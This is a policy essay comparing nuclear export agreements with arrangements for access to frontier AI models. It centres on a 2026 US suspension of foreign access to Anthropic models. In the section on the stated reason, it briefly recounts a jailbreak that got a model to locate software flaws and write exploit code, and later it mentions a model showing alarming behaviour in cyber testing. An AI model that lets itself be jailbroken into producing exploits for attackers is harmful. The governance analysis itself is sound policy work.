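The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. According to Lawfare, such a notice takes effect at once, without the public comment period a regulation normally needs. Its legal reach is uncertain, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer. Given the Commerce Department's earlier advice on remote use, foreign customers had little reason to expect this kind of order.

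#### The stated reason

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards.

The method came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

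Administration officials, however, said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government has not published its evidence. Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor, but rivals can easily check its claim that other models could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was a weak reason for a worldwide cutoff.

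On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department who would decide whether to restore access, on what criteria and by when (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, released by Representative Sam Liccardo's office). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

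#### Reactions abroad

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

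Europe had started looking for alternatives before the cutoff. On 3 June the Commission proposed a package on chips, cloud computing and AI with an estimated €422 billion of investment over ten years, though it had not settled how to pay for it. The order gave supporters of such plans a concrete example of a supply cutoff.

Anthropic's chief executive met G7 leaders in France the following week, but the meeting produced no agreement on access. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel expects such cutoffs to push more countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

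Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls a similar loss of trust in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance drove foreign customers to look for non-American technology. The Obama administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but European courts still struck down two data-transfer arrangements with the United States. Kerry's comparison suggests that confidence in a service takes much longer to restore than the service itself.

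#### Partial return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, and to their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

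The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

Foreign defenders waited longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Glasswing's international partners. Axios reported that the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos at the start of July, though it already had OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model. The European Union had joined Pax Silica only the week before.

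ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The news came 100 days after the June announcement, and the agency could not yet use the newer version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The export order caused only part of the delay, because Europe also had to arrange secure access.

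Under the June settlement, the government can still reimpose the licence requirement. In its letter of 30 June, the Commerce Department reserved the right to do so if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for this decision and promises neither notice nor an appeal. Customers abroad were not parties to the settlement and have no rights under it.

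### How much time a recipient has

A large power reactor typically stops for refuelling about every 18 months, when the operator replaces roughly a third of the fuel. If deliveries stopped on a random day and the operator had no spare fuel, the reactor could run for nine more months on average. With one reload in storage, the average would rise to 27 months. The operator could extend this by running the reactor at lower power.

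A reactor can keep running on fuel already delivered, which leaves time for diplomacy if supply is interrupted. The Tarapur station did so during the months of negotiations before France took over its supply. An 18-day embargo would have only about a one-in-thirty chance of overlapping with a particular reactor's refuelling date, and even then the new fuel would normally already be on site.

Anthropic's foreign customers had no reserve comparable to the fuel already in a reactor, and they lost access to Fable 5 on the day of the order. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, whereas the usual interval between reactor refuellings is about 13,000 hours, nearly 9,000 times as long.

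However, an AI customer can replace a lost supply more easily than a reactor operator can. Most Fable 5 users could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, whereas a reactor cannot switch to coal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a business may first need to check data rules, its promises to customers and whether the replacement works properly. But the models had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on them.

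A model would be harder to lose the longer it had been in use. The AI researcher Jonas Geiping, quoted by The Decoder, argues that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI because AI is used throughout the ordinary economy. A cutoff during a diplomatic dispute could damage companies as well as defence. Reactor fuel is a better comparison in this respect, particularly where one station supplies much of a region's electricity.

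Countries with their own data centres have more time in one respect. If Washington blocked chip sales to G42, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would continue to work for several years. But a closed American model running on them could stop working the day Washington ordered its developer to cut off access, because the developer has to obey wherever the computers are.

### What a company can promise

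Microsoft made one of the best-known pledges to continue service in April 2025, after President Trump's tariffs had alarmed European governments. Its European Digital Commitments included a promise to "pursue litigation in court" if any government ordered it to stop cloud operations in Europe, according to RUSI. Microsoft said it would write the commitment into its contracts with European governments. It also planned to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary.

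The promise to sue has value because a government may hesitate if it expects a public court case. But a company must usually obey an order while it challenges it, and export controls are hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but it could not ask a judge to find the decision unreasonable. Lawfare considers the legal basis of the June order at least plausible on its face.

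Anthropic obeyed the June order and negotiated, which restored access to its models in 18 days. A lawsuit might not have done that. Negotiating also meant that the company and the government settled the terms without the foreign customers who had lost access.

A company can make more reliable promises about its own conduct. Spencer Fane suggests contracts that require prompt notice of any government action, lower fees during a suspension, help moving to another model, and eventually a right to terminate. A hospital might also ask its provider to test an older model on the hospital's work every few months, so that a fallback is ready. These measures would limit the harm from losing a model, though they would not restore it.

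Since August 2026 the European Commission has had full powers under the EU's AI Act to require access to advanced models to evaluate them. It could demand access from Anthropic while an American order forbade the company to provide it, and Anthropic could not obey both. The Commission's authority concerns testing and would not entitle an electricity company in Spain to use Mythos on its own software.

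Only the US government could give the missing assurance. It could promise partner governments advance notice, published grounds for suspension, and a right to keep using an existing model while the two sides consult. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process so that controls do not become "something that gets imposed". Such a promise would have limits, as Tarapur shows, because Congress can change the law after an administration has signed. A written commitment is still valuable. The 1963 agreement gave Carter a reason to overrule his own regulator twice, and European customers had no comparable agreement to rely on in June 2026.

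A serious argument against making the promise too strong is that a model, unlike uranium, can become more dangerous after delivery if someone discovers a new way to prompt it. The supplier may then need to withdraw it within hours. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that Mythos 5 showed alarming behaviour during cyber testing in July, weeks after Washington had restored access. An assurance would need an emergency exception, and governments would argue about what counts as an emergency. A short time limit on suspensions would help. For example, the supplier could suspend a model at once but would have to restore it after 14 days unless it gave the recipient its evidence.

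### Substitutes for a reserve

A fuel reserve works because uranium stored in cylinders stays usable for decades. A similar reserve is harder to create for AI, though several arrangements could give recipients some of the same assurance.

#### Several suppliers

Buying from two companies protects a customer if one of them goes bankrupt or has a technical failure, but it protects much less against government action, which could stop both. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of a serious interruption in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.25 percent. If one government order would stop both, the chance of losing both could be close to 5 percent.

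Most of the strongest closed models come from American companies, so a European ministry that uses both Anthropic and OpenAI is less exposed to one company withdrawing access, but no less exposed to the US government restricting it. OpenAI's newest model also needed government clearance that June. India's Tarapur nuclear plant had a better alternative to American supply, because the French could make fuel to the same specification. Geiping judges that Mistral, the leading French AI developer, has "fallen far behind" over the past two years.

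Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several providers of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with models such as Mythos, and would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. This would give the supplier something to lose, as the United States had at Tarapur, where Carter worried that India could drop the safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all control important parts of the chip supply chain, a possible source of leverage. Threatening to withhold those parts would hurt everyone, so it would be a poor response to an 18-day interruption but a more reasonable one to a long embargo.

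#### Models in the recipient's country

*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, argues that hosting data and computing in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cutoff of American services. It also mentions Adobe's 2019 decision to suspend its services in Venezuela after an American executive order, which shows that sanctions can affect ordinary software. Adobe soon obtained a licence to continue.

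Continued supply depends on who can stop the system. If an American cloud company runs the data centre, its staff can switch the model off, whether they are in Paris or Seattle. If local staff run a sealed copy with no connection to the developer, the developer cannot switch it off remotely, but the developer has to trust the recipient with the weights.

A time-limited key could be a compromise. The developer would install encrypted weights on chips designed to keep them hidden from the operator. The system would run only with a valid digital key, which the developer would renew before it expired. With an 18-month key, the recipient would have about as much warning as a reactor operator. With a 30-day key, it could have kept running the system throughout the June suspension if the order had come just after a renewal.

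The longer the key lasts, the better it protects the recipient, but the longer the supplier is unable to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. The arrangement also depends on hardware that a determined government could not break open, which is hard to achieve when that government owns the building. This approach would suit a model already on general sale better than one like Mythos 5.

#### Weights in escrow

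Software companies sometimes deposit their source code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the company goes bankrupt. A developer could do the same with a model's weights. The third party could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five governments or institutions, so that any three could unlock them together but no single one could release them or block their release.

The IAEA fuel bank is a precedent for neutral release conditions, but holding AI model weights in escrow would raise problems that the bank does not have. A country that receives fuel gets enough for a few refuellings and must then buy more, whereas a country that receives weights keeps the model permanently. The depositary would also be an attractive target for thieves.

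The other problem is that an escrow copy would become outdated. Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and version 5.1 was out by September. If the developer replaced the copy once a year, it would often be several versions behind, and an old model may be inadequate for cyber defence when attackers have newer ones. Unlike a promise to supply reactor fuel, a promise to supply a model therefore has to specify whether it covers only one version or also its successors.

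The United States would also have to consent to escrow in advance, because it could forbid the original deposit and penalise a depositary that released American technology against its wishes. By consenting, officials would give up the power that Lutnick reserved in June. They accepted something similar with the fuel bank, because reactor fuel alone does not give a country a bomb and the bank might discourage it from enriching uranium. They might also support escrow for a model a generation old, whose abilities other developers had already matched, but it would be very hard to justify for the newest model with dangerous skills.

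#### Open-weight models

A downloaded open-weight model is the nearest existing equivalent to a national fuel reserve. Nobody can recall the copy, and a government can test it before it is needed. The government still needs chips and skilled staff to run it. It would be sensible to have both in place before a crisis, since the government may be unable to buy chips after a supplier has imposed controls.

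The Amazon case offers some evidence that this reserve could be useful. Kimi K2.7 has open weights, and Anthropic found that it could do the work described in the jailbreak report. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A foreign hospital that lost Fable 5 could therefore have found a workable substitute for many tasks, but a power company could not have replaced Mythos 5 if it needed that model to search its systems for hidden flaws.

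The stock also has to be renewed, and Hein warns against relying on commercial companies to keep publishing weights. A company may publish its models while it is trying to win customers and stop once it has them, and China's government could also restrict releases. Existing copies would still work, but they would gradually fall behind the models that attackers and competitors use.

Some governments are therefore trying to produce models themselves. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that medium-sized countries pool their chips, electricity, data and researchers to train frontier models together, with guaranteed access for members. However, Europe has only about a tenth of the United States' AI computing capacity, and nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods of training across separate data centres at frontier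 scale. Until such a project succeeds, a European government can depend most on the models it has already downloaded and the chips it already owns.

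## Return rights and termination

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once a government has downloaded it. Nuclear suppliers wanted to be able to recover their exports, so Section 123 requires agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons to give the United States a right of return. It can demand back the material and equipment it supplied, along with any plutonium made with them. Ending supply is a separate, milder step that stops future deliveries but does not recover past ones.

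### Triggers for return and for an export ban

The return right in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* has only two triggers, a nuclear explosion and the end of the recipient's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Neither trigger covers a government that keeps its safeguards agreement in force but hides material from the inspectors. Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act lists more conduct that halts exports, including a serious violation of safeguards.

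| What a recipient without nuclear weapons does | Return right required by Section 123 | Export ban under Section 129 | Return right in the UAE agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explodes a nuclear device | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ends its IAEA safeguards agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seriously violates that agreement without ending it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reprocesses American fuel without consent | No | Yes | Yes |
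| Builds an enrichment plant without American technology | No | Only if this breaks its 123 agreement or directly helps it make a bomb | Yes |
| Helps another such country towards a bomb | No | Yes, unless it is making enough progress towards stopping | Only if it also breaks one of the listed articles |
| Sponsors terrorism, according to the State Department | No | Yes | No |

The president can prevent most of these bans. Except in terrorism cases, a ban begins only when the president finds that the conduct took place, and the law sets no deadline for that finding. The president can then waive the ban by determining that it would seriously harm non-proliferation objectives or endanger the common defence and security. Congress has 60 days of session to block the waiver, but since 2008 this has required a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

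The terrorism ban, which Congress added in 2005, is harder to waive. The president must certify that a waiver will not increase the risk of the country acquiring nuclear weapons or reactors, so few useful exports could qualify. Safety equipment such as radiation monitors and inspection cameras is mostly exempt from the ban. A 2010 law also bars nuclear export licences for countries with companies that the United States has sanctioned over certain weapons-related dealings with Iran, although Kerr and Nikitin note that the president can waive this too.

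Section 129 applies only to conduct after 10 March 1978, so it does not cover India's first nuclear test. It did cover India's 1998 tests, but the Hyde Act of 2006 allowed the president to waive the resulting ban. The Hyde Act would not prevent a new ban if India tested again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011).

### The Emirati and Indian clauses

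The UAE agreement gives the United States a much broader return right than the law requires. Under Article 13, the United States may demand return after a material violation of any of six articles, which cover storage and retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment, sensitive plants, physical protection, military use, and safeguards. Possessing an enrichment plant is therefore enough to trigger the right, even if the plant has no American parts and has never operated. The Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that no other 123 agreement had this condition.

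Article 13 also protects the UAE. A violation must be material for the United States to demand return, although one speaker at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing (2009) said that failure to adhere to "any aspect" of the agreement would be enough. American officials must also consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it was an accident that the UAE can correct, they must try to allow a reasonable time to do so. The United States must also pay fair market value for anything it takes back, promptly after removing it.

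According to President Obama's message to Congress on the agreement, the United States may also require the UAE to send plutonium or enriched uranium to America or a third country in exceptional circumstances of proliferation concern, even if the UAE has not breached the agreement. Negotiators copied this right from the 1981 agreement with Egypt. It could be useful if a partner government had kept all its promises but was about to lose control of its territory.

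India's 2008 agreement does not list triggers or mention nuclear tests. Either side may end it for any reason on one year's written notice. A side that has given notice and stopped cooperating may demand return, but it loses that right if it does not do so before the agreement ends.

A side that wants to leave must consult the other before it stops cooperating. Both must consider whether the conduct that prompted this was a response to a changed security environment or to similar action by another country. If Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon and India then did the same, for example, India could argue that Washington should not end the agreement. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the consultations would not limit the American right to leave.

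The American and Indian governments described these terms differently to their own legislatures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Minding the Gaps* (2008) compares their statements. American officials told Congress that they could give notice, stop cooperation at once, and then ask for everything back, including unused fuel. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told the Indian parliament that the agreement did not affect India's right to test. The chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged the return right but said that cooperation could not stop abruptly.

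The payment terms give India more control over any return. The United States must pay India the market value of anything it takes back, plus the costs that removal causes, before removing it. The two governments must also agree on the quantity, the method and the amount of compensation. India could reasonably claim for lost electricity. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about $400 million of electricity a year. A dispute over that sum could delay the return for years.

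India also kept a right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop, and the return clause does not override it. Neither the cooperation agreement nor India's safeguards agreement defines these measures. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they probably mean burning India's own fuel in the reactors and ending inspections there. Washington might therefore lose the inspections too if it demanded its fuel back.

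### What the United States has recovered

The United States is not publicly known to have formally invoked a return right. No partner that accepted the 1978 terms has since tested a nuclear device or ended its safeguards, so the triggers in Section 123 have not been met.

In older disputes, the United States usually ended supply and left what it had delivered in place. The reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test used American heavy water, and American officials had interpreted their agreement with India to rule out even a "peaceful" explosion. The United States eventually stopped nuclear exports to India, but spent American fuel is still at Tarapur. It also supplied a research reactor in Tehran with about five kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the 1960s. It ended supply after the 1979 revolution, and the fuel stayed in Iran.

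The United States has recovered nuclear material when it had people on site or strong influence over the government. In 1975, American technicians removed the fuel from a research reactor at Da Lat, South Vietnam, weeks before the North won the war. Taiwan, which depended on the United States for reactor fuel and military protection, sent back a little under a kilogram of plutonium in the late 1970s after American officials objected to some of its laboratory work.

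#### Research-reactor fuel

The closest regular practice is the negotiated take-back of research-reactor fuel. Under this programme, the Energy Department accepts used American fuel from abroad and stores it in the United States. In a 2004 audit, GAO counted 34 countries with American highly enriched uranium that the programme covered. Reactor operators generally want to take part because used fuel is expensive to store and guard. When the United States let an earlier programme lapse in 1988, operators abroad pressed for a new one.

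Most of the uranium has not come back, even with willing partners. GAO (2011) reports that 12,400 of the roughly 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported were not eligible for return. Most of that was in the German, French and Japanese reactor fuel that officials had never checked against an inventory, and another 2,000 kilograms were in Euratom countries. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *GAO report on U.S. ability to account for its nuclear material overseas* (2011) reports that the programme had removed more than 1,240 kilograms, about a quarter of the 5,100 that were eligible and 7 percent of the total.

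The United States can take back only material that it has an approved way to store or dispose of. In the 1990s South Carolina went to court to keep foreign research-reactor fuel out of the state. Officials also need to know which material to ask for. A later GAO audit found that the Energy Department had not finished ranking the material abroad by how urgently it needed to be returned or disposed of.

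A power reactor would be much harder to return than research fuel. Its pressure vessel weighs several hundred tonnes and becomes radioactive in use, and its used fuel has to cool for years before anyone can ship it. For a power station, then, the return right is useful mainly as a threat in negotiations.

### The same breach under three forms of supply

Suppose a data-centre company in a partner country has promised not to serve the armed forces of any country under an American arms embargo. Its American supplier discovers that a subsidiary has been giving one of those forces access for six months. The available remedies depend on what the supplier provided.

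If the provider supplied hosted access, it can close the account at once, as the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed on a larger scale. The company has nothing to return because it never held the model, but the army keeps six months of answers, including any software the model wrote for it. If the company also resold access to hospitals through the same account, the hospitals lose their service too.

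Any chips already supplied under a corporate AI deal stay in the data centre when the deal ends. Just Security points out that the United States could retract or limit export licences if a Gulf state broke the terms of its deal, which would stop later shipments. American export rules also forbid anyone to use, service or finance an item they know was involved in a violation. Continued use of the chips would therefore break American law, but American officials cannot enforce it inside the data centre without the host government's help.

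Refusing to supply spare parts would have little effect for years. If the company had 35,000 chips, lost 5 percent of them each year and received no replacements, about 30,000 would still be working after three years.

The supplier would have a stronger claim to the chips if it leased them instead of selling them, as the United States leased uranium to Israel in 1955. A bank that financed the chips could take them as security for its loan. Either would probably still need a local court order to recover the chips, and the host government might not enforce it.

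Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. This would go further than a location check, which can show that a chip has moved but cannot turn it off. The Gulf chips are not known to have a licence control. Nvidia publicly rejected built-in "kill switches" in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Buyers also have reason to object, because a seller could use the control in an unrelated dispute.

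If the company had received model weights, the supplier could only ask it to delete them. Wiped disks and a signed declaration would not rule out a second copy, so even an honest company could not prove it had complied. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection, so the subsidiary could have sent the whole model to someone else on the first day.

American regulators already order companies to delete AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with customers' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The commission could not be certain that no copy survived, but American courts could punish Everalbum and its managers for lying. A foreign army or ministry would have much less to fear from a false declaration.

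### Penalties and arbitration

A supplier that cannot recover its chips or weights can still ask for money. The best-known AI access deal with such a remedy is Microsoft's agreement with G42. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would not have to rely on Emirati courts, and it could pursue G42's assets in many countries, because more than 170 have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to recognise most foreign arbitration awards.

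The public does not know how large the penalties are or exactly which conduct leads to them. Since no government is a party to the deal, Washington would depend on Microsoft to bring a claim, which would reduce the value of Microsoft's own stake in G42. Under a 123 agreement, the government whose security is at risk can act for itself.

A party may also be able to avoid a breach if its promise is worded narrowly. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in 2024, which helped clear the way for Microsoft's investment. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that control of those assets then moved to a new investment vehicle. The UAE's national security adviser controls both that vehicle and G42. If G42 had promised only not to hold Chinese shares itself, the transfer would not have breached that promise. A promise that also covered companies under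 the same control would rule out such a transfer and give an arbitrator a clearer term to enforce.

The US government can impose its own penalties under export law, as it did on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. To regain access it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept outside compliance monitors.

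ZTE gave in quickly because it needed a constant flow of American parts to make its products. A data-centre operator with chips already installed could hold out much longer. But the escrow account is still useful for AI access deals, because a supplier that cannot take back its product could keep a deposit instead.

The deposit would have to be large if breaches were hard to detect. If the barred army would pay the company $50 million for access and the supplier had a one-in-five chance of finding out, the deposit would have to be more than $250 million for the company's expected loss to exceed its gain. No published AI access deal includes a deposit.

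The Commerce Department can penalise G42 more simply by letting its exemption from chip licences expire in April 2027. Officials would not need to prove a breach, and G42 has no agreed opportunity to correct one.

### Protecting the recipient

An AI company that hosts its model can cut off a customer's access, so it does not need a right of return like the one in Section 123 agreements. This leaves the customer with most of the risk of a mistaken accusation, because it loses the service before it can contest the decision. In a nuclear dispute, the recipient can keep its reactor running on fuel already delivered. Handing over model weights would shift most of the risk to the supplier, which could not switch them off, and this helps explain why no published deal promises weights to a government.

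Hosted-access contracts could still include the protections that the Emirati clause gives the recipient. A contract could list the breaches that justify closing an account and treat accidental ones differently from deliberate ones. If one of a ministry's 5,000 users passed answers to a barred army, the provider could block that user immediately, give the ministry a few weeks to investigate, and close the whole account only if the ministry refused to act. It could also refund any fees the ministry had paid in advance.

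The provider would still both accuse the ministry of a violation and decide whether one had occurred. India's agreement partly addresses this problem. If either government wants to end cooperation because the other has violated a safeguards agreement, a "crucial factor" is whether the IAEA's board has found a violation. No international body makes such findings about AI, but a contract could give the decision to an arbitrator. The arbitrator would need the usage logs, which the provider keeps on its own servers. The ministry would therefore want a right to its own copy from the start of the contract, since it might otherwise have to defend itself using only the records the provider chose to produce.

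## The case for copying the nuclear model, premise by premise

Many people have recommended nuclear-style rules for AI, but no published proposal appears to use Section 123 as its model. The closest ones borrow from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. Two of them are detailed enough to compare with a 123 agreement.

### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

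*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI hardware to found a club whose members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. They would share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also coordinate controls on exports of chips and cloud computing so that outsiders could not undercut the rules.

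Each recipient could choose the help it wanted, from subsidised use of frontier models to local computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, warns that generous sharing could backfire if a government took the chips and model weights and then left the club.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the same principle. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards.

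The agreement would come in four stages. First, chipmakers and their largest customers would report every transfer to a registry, which could begin with only six companies. Members would then record who was responsible for each chip and audit those records at random. After that, they would require security features in the chips. They would refuse chips to countries outside the system only in the last stage. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

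| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | 123 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States, its democratic allies and most other willing states | Chip-producing countries and those that accept the safeguards | The United States and one partner |
| The recipient accepts | Common safety standards for frontier AI, and export controls against outsiders | Safeguards on frontier AI, and tracking of its chips | The nine criteria |
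| The recipient gets | A share of the benefits, in a form it helps to choose | Permission to import the best chips in large numbers | Eligibility to buy American reactors and fuel |
| Who checks | Expert inspectors and other members | The International AI Agency | The IAEA |
| After a breach | Expulsion, and loss of frontier hardware and software | No more of the best chips until the country complies | An end to supply, and for the worst breaches a demand for return |

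Under both proposals, a group of suppliers would apply the same rules to everyone, whereas a 123 agreement lets the United States bargain with each partner separately. Neither proposal includes a right to demand chips back.

### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

These proposals are part of a large literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress problems with the idea. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, and governments agree less widely about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

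People who know the nuclear system well are often more cautious about copying it. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those calling for an IAEA-like body, and several nuclear specialists among those advising against it.

Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because we can also learn from failed nuclear policies. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could object to a US-led club of chip suppliers for the same reason.

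Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

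Most of this debate concerns international agencies and treaties. Someone who wants AI access deals to follow Section 123 has to defend a narrower argument, which rests on five premises:

1. The nuclear bargain slowed the spread of weapons.
2. The supplier holds a lasting chokepoint.
3. Recipients want supply more than a capability of their own.
4. Governments can tell dangerous use from peaceful use.
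5. The supplier's government can speak for the supplier.

### Premise 1: the nuclear bargain slowed the spread of weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the political scientist William Spaniel writes that more than five times as many could develop them. He attributes the difference to agreements in which other governments offered concessions. Such concessions can include military protection or sanctions relief as well as reactors, so the estimate does not show how much 123 agreements contributed.

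#### India's test in 1974

India is the standard counterexample to the premise. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, which used American heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but Canada had no right to inspect it. India then built its own reprocessing plant and separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device containing about six kilograms of that plutonium under the Rajasthan desert.

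India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which sounded less absurd then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and extracting gas. Canada and the United States had told India that they did not accept that its promises allowed such explosions. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently in 1976, but India kept the reactor.

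The case shows what can happen when a supplier relies on a promise whose meaning is disputed, without inspections to check it. Congress addressed both problems in the 1978 Act, so the test is weak evidence against the modern 123 agreement but much stronger evidence against loose terms. The published AI access deals require even less than Canada did in 1956, since none contains a promise of peaceful use.

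#### The statistical dispute

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analyses more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, so its findings don't rest on India alone. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

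A government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so the agreements might result from its interest in a bomb rather than cause it. Critics replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal the next year (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010). In a separate book, one of them, Matthew Kroenig, traced the risk to sensitive assistance, a narrower category that includes help with enrichment and reprocessing.

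The main rebuttal with new data is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which tested power programmes instead of agreements. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, the data record whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. The number of weapons programmes in the table below is calculated from Miller's rates.

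| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, countries with energy programmes started weapons programmes two and a half times as often as the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if energy programmes made no difference.

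Miller then ran nine statistical models, which controlled for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries in different ways. In seven of them, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

Miller acknowledges that such rare events limit what the tests can detect. The group with working reactors had only one weapons programme. A second would have doubled that group's rate to 0.34 percent, above the rate for countries without reactors.

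The order of events is firmer evidence. Seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, and only five of them had started an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began seeking weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued weapons.

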